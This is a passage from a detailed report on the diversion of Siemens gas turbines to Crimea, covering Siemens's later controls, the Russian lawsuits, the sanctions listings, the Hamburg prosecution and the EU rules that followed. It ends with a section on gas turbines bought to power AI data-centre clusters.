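Outsiders made each of the main discoveries. Kommersant's journalists read the tenders, a local photographer recorded the first cargo, forum users and Yaresko traced the barge, and Reuters found people on the project who would talk. None of them needed Siemens's cooperation, but they depended on things Siemens could not count on, such as a careless tender and a photographer interested in heavy cargo.

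The first photographs of the turbines in Crimea came only two days after the tug reached Sevastopol, but ten to eleven months after SGTT handed over the turbines in August 2016. The resale that enabled the diversion had gone largely unnoticed for well over a year.

Siemens had distrusted its customer since September 2016, but it confirmed each shipment only after press reports. There is no good evidence that it found the turbines before the press did. Its "reliable sources" may have contacted it before 5 July. If so, its statement on 7 July that it had no credible evidence was misleading.

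The public record does not show that a government was the first to find the turbines. Germany's economics ministry had no immediate comment on 5 July, and a week later the government was asking Siemens to explain what had happened. An intelligence service could have known earlier and kept quiet. The key pictures came from people on the ground. Siemens, Reuters and Euromaidan Press do not credit a satellite image with finding the turbines, although Moeller was confident in 2016 that one would.

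The turbines were already in Crimea when the diversion was discovered, but nobody had started them yet. In Reuters' *Russia will struggle to turn on Siemens turbines in sanctions-bound Crimea* (2017), ten industry specialists said that starting them without engineers from Siemens or its partners would be difficult and expensive. According to Reuters, no Russian company had ever done this, but most of the ten thought it was possible.

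## July 2017 to 2019: Siemens's new controls, the Moscow lawsuits and the sanctions

On 21 July 2017, the day it accepted that all four turbines were in Crimea, Siemens announced four changes to its Russian business. Kyiv Post reproduces them:

1. Siemens would sell its whole stake in Interautomatika.
2. It had begun to end a licence agreement with Russian companies for combined-cycle equipment.
3. It would stop delivering power equipment to state-controlled Russian customers under existing contracts while it set up new controls.
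4. It would replace or suspend its two employees on Interautomatika's supervisory board during an investigation.

Three of the steps dealt with Siemens's own connections to the Crimean plants. Interautomatika had bid openly for work on those plants in February 2016, and Siemens had either not heard about the bid or not acted on it. Selling its stake in the company ended an awkward connection, but Siemens also lost some influence. As the owner of nearly half the company, with two people on its board, Siemens had been able to ask about contracts and object to them.

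Similarly, ending the licence could cut off future drawings and technical help, but the Russian companies would keep what they had already learned.

Siemens also limited new gas turbine business in Russia to SGTT and a wholly owned subsidiary in Moscow. In 2015 and 2016, SGTT had sold turbines to one Technopromexport company while Interautomatika bid for work from the other, and apparently nobody compared the sale with the bid. Having fewer sellers gave Siemens a better chance of noticing such an overlap, although SGTT, which had made the original sale, was still one of them.

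### Controlled delivery

The new controls in the third step were the most important change. Siemens said they were permanent and went well beyond what the law required. It would ship equipment only after confirming for itself that the equipment could be installed at the contracted destination. It would then control the delivery, and its own staff would set the equipment on its foundation.

In August 2016, SGTT made the mistake of releasing the turbines on the basis of a letter from the buyer. To prevent this, the new rule requires Siemens to have evidence before dispatch that the site can take the turbine, which is much harder for a buyer to fake. The rule would probably have kept two of the four turbines in St Petersburg, because the Taman plan had no place for them.

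Siemens's handover of the turbines at the St Petersburg warehouse made the diversion possible. If Siemens controls the transport and keeps custody until a turbine reaches its site, a buyer has to seize the turbine openly to divert it.

Siemens staff now have to install the turbine themselves, so they must be there when it arrives. This is a stronger safeguard than the earlier location check at start-up, which the buyer could avoid by hiring someone else to start the turbine.

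It makes sense for the seller's control to end once the turbine is on its foundation, because an installed turbine is slow and expensive to remove. This worked against Siemens in Crimea, but it also helps keep a turbine at the right site.

The rule does not stop an owner from dismantling a turbine years later or selling the whole plant to someone else. It also shifts more of the risk of delay to the seller, because a customer whose site is late may have paid for a turbine it can't collect. Technopromexport had gone to the police when Siemens withheld only auxiliary equipment. A seller is safer if the contract makes delivery conditional on a confirmed site, because it can then hold the turbine without breaching the contract.

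### An easy first test in Tatarstan

On 18 December 2017, Siemens won its first major Russian order since the scandal, for a 495 MW plant in the Tatarstan region. It promised to keep "full control over the delivery and installation of equipment", according to Euromaidan Press' *Siemens fails to convince Russian court that it was duped in Crimea*.

Siemens did not mention the new rule in its own announcement, but the contract made the rule easy to follow. Siemens was the general contractor, working with the Turkish company ENKA, so it would build the plant its turbines were for. The customer, the industrial group TAIF, also had an obvious use for them, since the plant would power a growing petrochemical complex and burn by-products from its production.

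The order shows that Siemens could still sell turbines in Russia on these terms. It is weaker evidence that the rule works, because a general contractor would have supervised installation anyway. A customer like OAO Technopromexport, which bought the turbines separately and planned to have someone else build the plant, would be a harder test. The promise also dates from the signing, more than three years before the plant was due to start in May 2021, so it isn't evidence of how the delivery went.

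The Tatarstan plant had a capacity of 495 MW, the same as the upper limit in the 2016 tender for Taman. It needed two SGT5-2000E turbines, half as many as SGTT had delivered for Taman.

### Two lawsuits in Moscow

Siemens filed its first lawsuit on 11 July 2017. Bushuev reported that day, citing news agencies, that Siemens was also suing SGTT, its own joint venture. This was probably because SGTT had signed the contract that Siemens wanted to annul. SGTT later joined Siemens as a plaintiff, and in September it brought a second case.

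Both cases went to the Moscow Arbitration Court, which is a state court for commercial disputes, not a private arbitration tribunal.

In the first case, Siemens asked the court to invalidate both the contract for SGTT's sale of the turbines to OAO Technopromexport and the contract for that company's resale of them to OOO Technopromexport. The turbines would then go back to SGTT. TASS dates the resale to October 2016, which is probably a mistake for October 2015.

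This was a change from July, when Siemens had said it wanted the turbines returned to Taman. A return to SGTT made more sense, because at Taman the turbines would have been across the strait from Crimea, with the same owner and still no plant to go into.

Siemens offered to repay €150 million that it had received under the deal, according to UNIAN. That is about €38 million more than the contract price of the four turbines. Tax and payments for auxiliary equipment could explain the difference.

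In its own case, which UNIAN also covered, SGTT asked the court to invalidate the March 2015 sale and to remove the turbines from OOO Technopromexport's "illegal possession".

| Stage | Siemens's case | SGTT's case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filing | July 2017 | September 2017 |
| Court refuses interim measures | August 2017 | 27 November 2017 |
| Court dismisses the claim | 14 December 2017 | 10 January 2018 |
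| Appeal court upholds the dismissal | 1 March 2018 | By 9 April 2018 |

The requests for interim measures were the most urgent part of the litigation because Technopromexport could keep installing the turbines while the judges considered who should have them. In August 2017 the court refused to seize the turbines or ban their installation, as WorldECR's *Moscow court denies request by Siemens to return gas turbines* (2017) reports. The court also refused a later request, described by Interfax-Ukraine, in which Siemens added that running the turbines would wear them out and turn them into second-hand equipment, so the company would suffer a loss even if it won.

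On 14 March 2018 the appeal court rejected SGTT's appeal against the November refusal, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Court confirms dismissal of Siemens lawsuit in Crimean turbines case* (2018). By then the lower court had dismissed both claims. Even a final judgment in Siemens's favour would have come too late to stop the installation.

### Why Siemens lost

The court published its reasons for the first judgment on 21 December 2017. According to Euromaidan Press, the court held that Siemens had not proved that SGTT misunderstood the nature or subject of the contract when it signed. It also found no evidence that the two Technopromexport companies had deliberately misled SGTT about the deal.

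Siemens therefore had to show what the buyer intended in March 2015, but the clearest evidence of bad faith came later. Moving the turbines in 2017 broke the buyer's promise but did not prove that the promise was false when it was made, because the buyer's plans could have changed in those two years.

Siemens's best reported argument was that the resale was a sham that replaced one buyer with another. The resale contract left out the restrictions that SGTT had written into the original sale. This is good evidence that by October 2015 Technopromexport was trying to get around them, but SGTT had signed the original sale seven months earlier.

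Older evidence could have helped Siemens prove that the buyer had lied. A month before the sale, a Technopromexport manager had described two Crimean plants that the four turbines would fit. But he had done so at a public hearing, so the obvious reply was that Siemens could have found out too. That reply could also have hurt Siemens in Germany, where its protection under EU law depended partly on having had no reasonable cause to suspect a diversion.

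Technopromexport's representative argued in court that Siemens was not complaining about any violation of its civil rights and only wanted the turbines back to comply with EU sanctions, TASS reported. Sergei Chemezov, the head of Rostec, had already said Siemens had little or no chance of winning, because the parties were carrying out the contract.

The court decided that Siemens had failed to prove it was deceived, which does not establish that Siemens knew where the turbines would go. Euromaidan Press therefore reads too much into the judgment when it concludes that the court confirmed what many people thought obvious, that Siemens very probably knew. The judges were also ruling on a project that mattered a great deal to their own government, and Euromaidan Press itself leaves open whether they acted independently.

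After the appeal court turned them down, Siemens and SGTT applied to Russia's Supreme Court on 21 August 2018, according to TASS's *Siemens appeals to Russia’s Supreme Court in dispute over Crimea turbines* (2018). On 16 October, 15 months after Siemens first sued, TASS's *Russian Supreme Court turns down Siemens’ appeal against court rulings on Crimean* reported that the court had refused to take the case.

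### The failed attack on the Crimea clauses

The Technopromexport companies counterclaimed, asking the court to strike out three provisions of the March 2015 contract that tied the turbines to the Krasnodar region. They argued that Russia's constitution guarantees a single economic area in which goods move freely. Since Russia treats Crimea as its own territory, they said, a contract could not keep goods out of it. They also claimed that the provisions harmed Russian sovereignty.

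The court rejected this too, and Kyiv Post reports that the appeal court upheld the decision on 1 March 2018. It also reports that the court refused to hear Technopromexport's counterclaim when SGTT's case came up in January.

This result counts against the view that the judges simply gave Rostec whatever it asked for, but it did Rostec little harm because Technopromexport already had the turbines. A ruling that no supplier could keep its goods out of Crimea might also have frightened other foreign companies away from Russia. The judges may have considered this, but nothing in their reported reasons suggests they did.

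So the promise to keep the turbines out of Crimea was still legally binding, but the turbines stayed there. Part of the problem was that Siemens had asked to annul the contract, which would also have annulled the buyer's promises. A claim for breach would have relied on the Crimea clauses, but courts usually award compensation for a breach, and the buyer had already paid for the turbines. A fixed penalty for moving them would have given Siemens a clearer sum to demand.

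Even with a better-drafted contract, Siemens would have needed a Russian court. Shepherd and Wedderburn's *Violation of EU sanctions by Russia* (2017), a law firm's note on the November refusal, points out that only a Russian court could order the seizure, and that courts in a country opposed to sanctions are unlikely to help enforce them. The firm was a few weeks early in treating the November ruling as the end of the case, but its prediction was right. Choosing judges or arbitrators abroad would have been of limited help, because someone in Russia or Crimea would still have had to hand over the turbines.

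The clauses were more useful outside Russia. The EU and the US cited them when they imposed sanctions, and treated the turbines' move to Crimea as a breach by the buyer.

### The EU and US listings

On 4 August 2017, two weeks after Siemens confirmed that all four turbines were in Crimea, the Council of the European Union sanctioned three people and three companies. The US followed with sanctions on 26 January 2018 (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *Treasury Sanctions Additional Individuals and Entities in Connection with the Conflict*, 2018).

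| Person or company | EU reason, August 2017 | US reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Andrey Cherezov, deputy energy minister | Shared responsibility for the decision to move the turbines to Crimea | Russian government official (January 2018) |
| Evgeniy Grabchak, energy ministry department head | Responsible for developing Crimean power projects | Russian government official (January 2018) |
| Sergey Topor-Gilka, head of both Technopromexport companies | Led the negotiations with SGTT and was responsible for the transfer | Acted for both companies (January 2018) |
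| OAO Technopromexport | Bought the turbines and passed them to OOO Technopromexport | Operated in Crimea (December 2015) |
| OOO Technopromexport | Owned the turbines and moved them to Crimea | Operated in Crimea (January 2018) |
| Interautomatika | Took contracts for building the plants and installing the turbines | Not among the January 2018 listings |
| Power Machines | Not among the August 2017 listings | Supported both Technopromexport companies (January 2018) |

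The EU listing froze any assets the six had in the EU and banned the three men from travelling there. It also bars EU companies from supplying a listed company with money or goods. Before August 2017, an EU supplier dealing with Technopromexport had to ask where its equipment would go, but after the listing the destination hardly mattered because supplying the company was itself banned. If the Council had listed both companies in September 2014, when it listed Chemezov over the same Crimean plans, a direct sale by Siemens would have been illegal even for use in Taman.

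The freeze also complicated Siemens's offer in court to repay €150 million. When Siemens made the offer in December 2017, both Technopromexport companies had been under EU sanctions for four months. Siemens would probably have needed official permission for the refund or had to pay it into a frozen account.

The Council did not list Siemens or SGTT. In its stated reasons, it treated the seller as the victim of a broken contract, but it was deciding whom to sanction and had not ruled on what Siemens knew.

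Technopromexport brought a case against the Council in the EU's General Court on 17 October 2017 (Publications Office of the EU, *Sag T-722/17*). The August regulation is still in force, but that doesn't show whether the challenge succeeded, because the court can annul one company's listing and leave the others in place.

The US listings blocked any property that the listed people and companies had in the country and generally banned Americans from dealing with them. The Treasury noted that the buyer had given "repeated assurances" that it would not move the turbines to Crimea.

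The most surprising name was Power Machines, Siemens's partner in SGTT, which had not been on any sanctions list before, according to Interfax's *Dep Russian Energy Minister Cherezov included on U.S. sanctions list* (2018). The Treasury accused it of giving material support to both Technopromexport companies and said its director had publicly backed infrastructure projects in Crimea. The Treasury did not specify the support, but Power Machines had won the tender for the plants' steam turbines in 2015.

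US sanctions automatically extend to any company that is at least half owned by a listed company. Power Machines owned 35% of SGTT, so the sanctions did not extend to the joint venture. But Siemens had named SGTT as one of only two companies that could sell its gas turbines in Russia, and its partner in SGTT was now under US sanctions.

### How the Crimean plants started without Siemens

Reports of when the turbines started running conflict. On the day of the December 2017 judgment, TASS reported that both plants would open on 18 June 2018, while Meduza wrote that two of the four turbines were "reportedly" already in service. Meduza's report was probably wrong, or referred to tests. Six weeks later the US Treasury was still discussing what would happen if Russia managed to install the turbines, and in August 2018 TASS described the plants as under construction.

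President Putin formally opened both plants on 18 March 2019, the fifth anniversary of the treaty annexing Crimea. That was nine months after the date TASS had given and 18 months after the date Technopromexport had originally set for the first Sevastopol unit.

The ten specialists Reuters interviewed in 2017 expected difficulties without Siemens, but most thought the job was possible, and the plants' opening proved them right. The best public evidence of who helped concerns Interautomatika, which both Reuters' sources and the Council linked to the installation work.

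Siemens could keep its own technicians away from Crimea, but it could not withdraw what companies like Interautomatika already knew.

The turbines also need maintenance for as long as they run. Siemens's €380 million order in Tatarstan included a 13-year service agreement, but no EU company could lawfully provide one to the owners of the Crimean plants. In 2015, Vedomosti had cited anonymous sources describing a workaround that used Russian technicians and Siemens parts from China or Iran. This was workable because other plants in Russia already ran Siemens machines.

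### What became of the Taman project

Technopromexport eventually built a large gas plant in the Krasnodar region, using other turbines. In 2018, two years after the failed tender for Taman, the Russian grid operator SO UPS held another tender for the same part of the region. This led to the Udarnaya plant, whose first two units started in March 2024. Technopromexport completed the third that October, according to Interfax's *Rostec's TPE launches third generating unit at Udarnaya power plant* (2024). The plant has a capacity of 560 MW and cost 60 billion roubles, which industrial electricity customers will repay through their bills.

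Udarnaya is good evidence that the power shortage behind the Taman project was real. The area's demand peaked at 1,567 MW in the summer of 2023, while its own power stations had a capacity of about 184 MW at the end of that year. Siemens was therefore right that the area needed a plant, and Technopromexport was a plausible company to build it.

Technopromexport had bought four turbines for Taman, but Udarnaya, the plant it finally built, needed only two of that type. Udarnaya's two combined-cycle units have a total capacity of 450 MW, exactly what the energy minister had planned for Taman in January 2016. According to Interenergo's *Construction of Udarnaya TPP*, each is built around one GTE-160, the same type of turbine that SGTT had sold in 2015. A third unit, which makes the plant larger than the one planned, uses a smaller, Russian-designed turbine.

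Rostec (2024) presents Udarnaya as improving the electricity supply of both the Krasnodar region and Crimea. The broadest reported version of the buyer's 2015 promise about the Crimean grid would therefore have ruled out Udarnaya too.

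## 2018 to 2026: the German criminal case and later EU rules

While Siemens's lawsuits were still going through the Russian courts, prosecutors in Hamburg began investigating whether people at Siemens had known where the turbines would end up. The investigation started in May 2018 and became public that November, according to a Reuters report relayed by UNIAN. The first suspects were three German Siemens employees based in St Petersburg, SGTT's home city. Siemens said it was cooperating. Duane Morris' *Germany* (2018), a law firm's blog post, summarises Siemens's position that it had exported the turbines for use in Russia and knew nothing of their later move to Crimea.

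Siemens also clarified that the contract covered seven turbines, including three that were an option the buyer never took up. This helps explain why the contract was worth €213 million when the four turbines delivered were worth only €111 million.

Duane Morris' *Germany* (2021) reported that by December 2021 the prosecutors were investigating five people. Four were German, and three of those had worked for Siemens in Russia. The fifth was a Swiss national, whom later reports describe as a dual Swiss-French citizen.

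### The charges of March 2024

The prosecutors charged all five in early 2024, and the business weekly WirtschaftsWoche first reported the charges that March. In TASS's *Hamburg Prosecutor's Office files charges against five people for turbine supply*, a spokeswoman for the prosecutors says the charges are for "commercial" violations of the Crimea embargo's ban on sales, exports and supplies, and for complicity in them. The alleged conduct took place between 2015 and 2017.

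The charges centre on the shipment of the turbines, which prosecutors say went from the port of Hamburg to St Petersburg between November 2015 and January 2016, according to Euromaidan Press (2024) and Mind.ua's *Germany files charges over export of Siemens turbines to Crimea*. On those dates, the shipments began within weeks of OAO Technopromexport's agreement to resell the turbines to the builder of the Crimean plants. They ended at least six months before SGTT handed the turbines over in August 2016, which would have given SGTT time to finish machines built mainly in Germany.

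Under section 18 of Germany's Foreign Trade and Payments Act, breaking an EU export ban carries three months to five years in prison, or one to 15 years if the offender acted commercially. In German criminal law, acting commercially means intending to earn a continuing income from repeated offences. That is easier to show for a trader selling his own goods than for an employee on a salary.

The commercial element may also determine whether the case is still in time. The limitation period is 20 years for the commercial offence and five years for the basic one. Investigators can restart the five-year period, but normally not beyond ten years after the offence ended. The last turbines left Hamburg in January 2016, so if a court rejected the commercial element, the defence could argue that the export charge had expired. The prosecutors could reply that the conduct continued into 2017, or that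 the court proceedings had stopped the limitation period from running.

All five accused contest the charges, a Siemens spokesperson told Reuters in March 2024. Their individual arguments are not public. The spokesperson said that one of them still worked for Siemens, and that the company had supported the authorities since learning of the case in 2016. The turbines reached Crimea in 2017 and the investigation began in 2018, so the 2016 date may be a mistake, but it is also the year Siemens says it saw the first reliable signs of a breach. If the date is right, some German authority may have known of the problem months before the turbines arrived.

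### What prosecutors must prove about each person

Sending gas turbines to Russia was legal at the time, as the law firm Duane Morris notes in *Germany*, its post on the charges. The export broke the law only if the turbines were for use in Crimea, so the case against each person depends on what that person knew. Prosecutors allege that all five knew, when they helped with the export, that the turbines would go to the two Crimean power plants.

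Section 18 punishes only intentional breaches, but under German law people also act intentionally if they recognise a real possibility that they are breaking the ban and accept it. An employee who thought the turbines might well go to Sevastopol, and accepted that when shipping them, could be guilty, while one who saw the same risk but seriously trusted the customer's promises would not be. The Crimea clauses and the buyer's assurances are therefore useful evidence for the defence, although they did not keep the turbines out of Crimea.

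This is a harder test for prosecutors than the one in the Crimea regulation, which protects only people who had "no reasonable cause to suspect" a breach. Proving that Siemens staff should have noticed the warning signs would therefore not be enough to convict anyone. Negligence was an administrative offence with a fine of up to €500,000, and the time limit for imposing a fine has almost certainly passed.

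Prosecutors also can't combine what different employees knew. One employee might have known that the order was too large for Taman, and another that Interautomatika was bidding for work in Crimea, without either realising that the turbines were going there. A person is guilty of complicity only if they knew the essentials of someone else's offence and meant to help with it.

The dates make this harder, because some of the best public evidence appeared only after the turbines had left Germany.

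| Evidence | Date | Value for proving knowledge at the time of export |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plans for two Crimean plants, each with two 235 MW units | February 2015 | Useful if the accused knew of the plans and compared them with the order |
| Vedomosti's report that the turbines were for Crimea | June 2015 | Shows that Siemens had heard the claim, but not that the accused believed it |
| Resale to OOO Technopromexport | October 2015 | Strong if somebody told the accused, since it was not yet public |
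| Cut in the planned capacity at Taman | January 2016 | Limited, because most or all of the turbines had probably left |
| Crimean control-system tenders reissued for "Taman" | March 2016 | None for the export, but relevant to the August handover |
| Failed tender for the Taman plant | June 2016 | None for the export, but relevant to the August handover |

The regulation bans supplying turbines for use in Crimea as well as exporting them, and the period in the charges runs to 2017. Prosecutors could therefore also rely on what an accused person learned before the handover in August 2016. For the export, they would need emails, meeting notes or witnesses showing that someone had discussed the Crimean plants by January 2016.

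### Why the shipment from Hamburg matters

The contract was between two Russian companies, so the prosecutors needed a link to the EU. The shipment provides that link because it was carried out in Germany and the regulation expressly bans it. The shipping papers should show who arranged it and when.

The offence's location in Germany matters most for the Swiss-French suspect. Germany's Foreign Trade and Payments Act lets its courts punish German citizens for breaking an embargo abroad, even if the conduct is legal there, so it covers the other four suspects wherever they were working. This provision does not apply to the Swiss-French suspect, although the EU regulation binds him as a French citizen. German courts can still try him if he helped with an export from Hamburg, because the main offence took place in Germany.

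### Why the accused are individuals

Under German law, prosecutors cannot charge a company with a crime, but a company can receive an administrative fine if one of its senior people commits an offence or if poor supervision makes an offence possible. At the time of the Crimean deal, the fine for an intentional offence was usually capped at €10 million.

A company can still lose much more than that in a case against its staff. Siemens Energy now owns the turbine business. Its annual report, *Geschäftsbericht 2025* (2025), states that the proceedings are not directed against Siemens Energy, but that in 2024 the prosecutors asked the court to confiscate the value of the proceeds from third parties, which the report does not name.

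German courts can order confiscation from a company when someone commits an offence on its behalf and the company gains from it. They start from what the company received and do not have to deduct money it spent on the offence. If the third party is a Siemens company, the court could in principle order it to pay close to the full €111 million, even though no company is accused.

### Two executives sent to trial

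On 14 March 2025 the Hamburg regional court ordered a trial for two former Siemens executives and dropped the case against the other three, citing insufficient grounds, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Two ex-Siemens execs to be tried in Germany over Russia sanctions violations* (2025), a Reuters report. German judicial authorities have not named any of the accused.

A German court decides whether to open a trial from the case file, before hearing any witnesses, and opens one if it thinks a conviction is likely. The judges therefore considered the evidence against the two executives strong enough to test in court, but they did not find them guilty. Without the court's detailed reasons, outsiders can't tell whether the other three seemed not to know about Crimea or had too little to do with the export. Either way, the court did not accept the prosecutors' claim that all five probably took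 part knowingly.

Siemens said the case was not directed against it and that the individuals no longer worked there, according to Brussels Signal's *German court puts ex-Siemens executives on trial for alleged Russian sanctions-busting*. The company declined to comment further on active proceedings.

The prosecutors appealed against the decision to drop the three cases. The two executives could not appeal against the order opening their trial, because German law does not allow defendants to do so.

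An appeal of this kind can give prosecutors a second chance. In an earlier foreign-trade case, Germany's Federal Court of Justice reassessed the likelihood of a conviction rather than only looking for legal errors (BGH, 2009). If Hamburg's higher regional court did the same, it could send all five to trial on the same evidence.

By December 2026 no appeal decision, trial date or verdict had become public. Siemens Energy's report for the year to September 2025 mentions the trial order against two people but not the appeal. Duane Morris' *Germany* page, which collects the firm's posts on German sanctions cases, has reports into late 2026 but none on this case. A decision on the appeal could easily have gone unreported, because the Hamburg prosecutors do not publish press releases online, but a verdict against former Siemens executives would have been much more likely to make the news.

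### Why other German cases moved faster

German courts have dealt with some much smaller cases more quickly. In 2026 a court sentenced two brothers to about four years each for 65 shipments of machinery to Russia in 2023 and 2024, according to Duane Morris. The machinery was worth about €833,000, less than a hundredth of the value of the turbines. In March 2026 another court convicted two people over the export of 111 luxury cars to Russia, sentenced one of them to six years in prison, and confiscated €20 million.

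A sanctions case can also succeed despite its age. A letter on criminal practice from BMWK, the German economy ministry, describes a more comparable case. In November 2024 a Stuttgart court sentenced a company director to seven years for supplying a Russian weapons maker in 2015 with six machine tools used to make sniper rifles. The offence was again a commercial breach of the sanctions the EU imposed in 2014.

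The cases differ mainly in how the goods reached the forbidden user. The two brothers admitted to exports that, prosecutors said, they had disguised through shell companies in Turkey and Kyrgyzstan. The Stuttgart director supplied a weapons maker. In the Hamburg case, the paperwork gave a lawful destination and ruled out Crimea. The employer of the accused had insisted on this paperwork, but prosecutors have to show that the accused knew it was false.

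### Article 12g: a contract clause against resale

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the EU has greatly extended Regulation 833/2014, its main law on trade with Russia. One addition, Article 12g, makes a type of end-use assurance compulsory. Since 20 March 2024, EU exporters selling certain goods to most non-EU countries have had to include a contract clause prohibiting re-export to Russia or for use in Russia. Sales to a short list of partner countries, such as the United States and Japan, are exempt.

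The article does not cover industrial gas turbines, including the heavy ones used in power stations. Its lists contain aviation goods (such as aircraft engines), jet fuel, firearms and "common high priority items", which are mostly electronics and machine tools that Russia needs for weapons.

Even with gas turbines on the list, the clause would not have fitted this sale, because it is meant to stop goods from reaching Russia through another country and the Taman turbines were openly intended for use in Russia. SGTT's contract already had a more suitable promise, which named the permitted region and prohibited use in Crimea.

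Article 12g improves on the Taman contract in dealing with breaches. The exporter must include "adequate remedies" in the contract and tell its national authority as soon as it learns of a breach. The European Commission's suggested wording includes termination and a penalty set as a percentage of the price. If a bank guarantee outside Russia had secured such a penalty, Siemens could have collected it without going to a Russian court, although Russia might have been willing to pay it to supply Crimea with power.

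The duty to report would probably have helped less, because Article 12g requires a report only when the exporter becomes aware of a breach. Siemens had suspicions in September 2016. The unauthorised resale was already a breach by then, but the buyer had concealed it.

### Article 8a: responsibility for foreign subsidiaries

The Crimea regulation does not mention foreign subsidiaries. The EU addressed that gap for the Russia sanctions in June 2024, when it added Article 8a to Regulation 833/2014. The article requires an EU company to use its "best efforts" to ensure that the foreign companies it owns or controls do not undermine those sanctions.

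Under the article, owning a company means holding at least half of it or having a majority interest in it. Siemens's 65% stake in SGTT would meet that definition. Its 45.72% stake in Interautomatika is too small, so the article would apply to that company only if Siemens controlled it in some other way, such as by appointing most of its board.

The best efforts required of a parent company depend on what it can actually do. The preamble to the June 2024 amendment mentions suitable policies, controls and procedures, and allows for a parent that has lost control of a subsidiary for reasons it did not cause, such as local legislation. The parent still can't leave sanctions compliance entirely to the subsidiary's managers.

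Article 8a has no product list of its own, so it covers gas turbines only as far as the regulation's other articles restrict supplying them to Russia. It protects only the measures in Regulation 833/2014, while the ban on supplying turbines to Crimea is in Regulation 692/2014. Article 8a alone would therefore not have applied to the Taman sale, even if it had existed in 2015.

A similar duty in the Crimea regulation would have required Siemens in Munich to have its own procedure for checking SGTT's sales near Crimea, and investigators could have asked to see it. Siemens could have cited the contract clauses and the buyer's letters as evidence that it had met the "best efforts" standard. Investigators could have replied that it was also able to check the public tenders or visit the site. Such a duty might also require measures like controlled delivery, which Siemens adopted only after the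 scandal.

Regulation 833/2014 has the same "no reasonable cause to suspect" protection as the Crimea regulation. According to the preamble to the same amendment, companies can't rely on this protection if they fail to do proper checks, which should take account of public or easily available information. The tenders for "Taman1" and "Taman2" come close to fitting that description. The preamble would make Siemens's "no reason to believe" answer harder to sustain today, though it only guides how courts read the law and does not create a separate duty.

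The EU now also bans the export of many industrial goods to Russia as a whole, so sellers of these goods no longer have to work out whether a product will stay in Russia or go on to Crimea.

### Directive 2024/1226: sanctions crimes

Before 2024, EU countries decided for themselves whether breaking sanctions was a crime. Directive 2024/1226, adopted in April 2024, requires all of them to make the main intentional breaches criminal, including selling or exporting banned goods. Governments had until 20 May 2025 to change their laws.

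The directive covers industrial gas turbines whenever EU sanctions prohibit supplying them, so it would apply to an intentional sale for use in Crimea. For exports worth at least €100,000, member states must set a maximum prison sentence of at least five years. That requirement would have changed little for the Hamburg defendants, since German law already allowed five years for an ordinary breach and more for a commercial one.

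The directive might have mattered most in cases of carelessness, but it requires countries to punish serious negligence only when the goods are on the EU's military list or its list of dual-use items, meaning civilian goods with military uses. The dual-use list includes some aircraft and marine gas turbines but not ordinary power-station turbines like the SGT5-2000E. A manager who had recklessly ignored the empty site at Taman would therefore not have committed a crime under the directive's minimum rules.

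The possible penalties for companies are much higher. Countries must set the maximum fine for illegal exports to at least 5% of a company's worldwide turnover or €40 million. For a group the size of Siemens, 5% would be several billion euros. Germany chose the fixed amount when it implemented the directive in early 2026, raising its maximum from €10 million to €40 million. It also made reckless breaches involving dual-use goods a crime.

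A €40 million fine would be about 36% of the price of the four turbines. That could deter a seller tempted to ignore warning signs, especially since the authorities can also take the proceeds. But the fine still depends on proving that someone senior committed an offence or failed to supervise properly, so evidence about what individual managers knew would remain just as important.

None of the tougher penalties can apply to the two executives, because Germany's constitution prohibits punishing people under a harsher law passed after the act. A milder later law can help a defendant, with exceptions for temporary laws. The Federal Court of Justice had to consider this question after an earlier reform of German foreign-trade law, in a case about technology deliveries to Iran (BGH, 2013). The Hamburg judges would likewise have to start from the law in force when the turbines left the port.

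## 2024 to 2026: gas turbines bought for AI clusters

An AI cluster is a large group of AI chips that work together, usually in one data centre, to train or run AI models. The largest clusters now need roughly as much electricity as Crimea used in 2017, and some AI companies generate their own with gas turbines. Most of the known turbine sales are to American buyers, and the legal disputes over the turbines have been about air pollution. But a maker that wanted to check the end use would have a harder job than Siemens had at Taman, because the delivery address doesn't show who will use the electricity or for what.

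### Why AI companies generate their own power

AI companies buy gas turbines mainly because they can get power from them sooner than from the grid. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile of the Memphis-area sites run by Elon Musk's company xAI, reports that utilities told xAI that power for its first cluster would take years. xAI instead brought in mobile gas generators in June 2024 and switched on Colossus 1 that September. In some American markets, including Virginia, the wait for grid power is more than five years.

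A delay can cost a seller of computing capacity far more than the turbines would. In May 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, agreed to pay xAI $1.25 billion a month for capacity at Colossus 1 and its larger neighbour, Colossus 2. A year's delay on a contract of that size would cost the seller $15 billion in revenue. A few weeks earlier, xAI's parent company, SpaceX, had agreed to buy mobile turbines and related equipment for about $2 billion.

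Other developers have followed xAI. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counts more than 350 campuses of over 100 MW announced since early 2021. Developers of the largest campuses, AI sites of several gigawatts, intend to build and run their own off-grid power supply. Others plan to combine grid power with smaller on-site generators. North America accounts for 80% of the power in the 2025 proposals.

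In February 2026 the US government announced that big technology companies must build their own power plants for their data centres, so that households would not face higher bills. According to Enerdata's *Doosan Energy will supply 2.7 GW of gas turbines*, the government named no companies and gave no details of how this would work.

Some of the turbines are a stopgap. Colossus 1 had 35 on site at its peak, but Cleanview found 12 in satellite images from May 2026, after the site got about 300 MW of grid power. The other 23 or so had presumably gone to another site or back to their owners.

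### Types of turbine and who makes them

| Type | Example | Output of one unit | Makers selling to this market |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large power-station turbine | Doosan DGT6-300H | 380 MW | GE Vernova, Siemens Energy, Mitsubishi Power, Doosan Enerbility |
| Small industrial turbine | Titan 130 and Titan 350 | 16.5 MW and 35 MW | Solar Turbines, part of Caterpillar |
| Turbine derived from a jet engine | Boom Superpower | 42 MW | GE Vernova, Boom Supersonic |

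The large turbines are the most similar to those that went to Crimea, though one Doosan unit produces more than twice as much power as a GTE-160. They suit permanent plants, often as part of a combined-cycle unit. The biggest such plan is in Encinal, Texas, where the American and Korean governments are backing a 6,472 MW combined-cycle plant next to a 5 GW AI campus. *텍사스 AI 전력시장 열린다⋯두산에너빌리티, 美 가스터빈 기회* (Hong, 2026) reports that the first phase should start in 2029 and the whole plant in 2032. As of October 2026, the developers had not chosen a turbine supplier.

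Four companies won all the orders that American customers placed for H-class turbines, which are large, efficient models, between January and early October 2026. Doosan won seven of the 18 turbines ordered, according to the Korean news site Newsway (2026). Newsway identifies the other three companies only by initial, with six turbines going to "G", four to "M" and one to "S", presumably GE Vernova, Mitsubishi and Siemens Energy. A government that wanted to track sales of large turbines in the United States would therefore have only four companies to ask.

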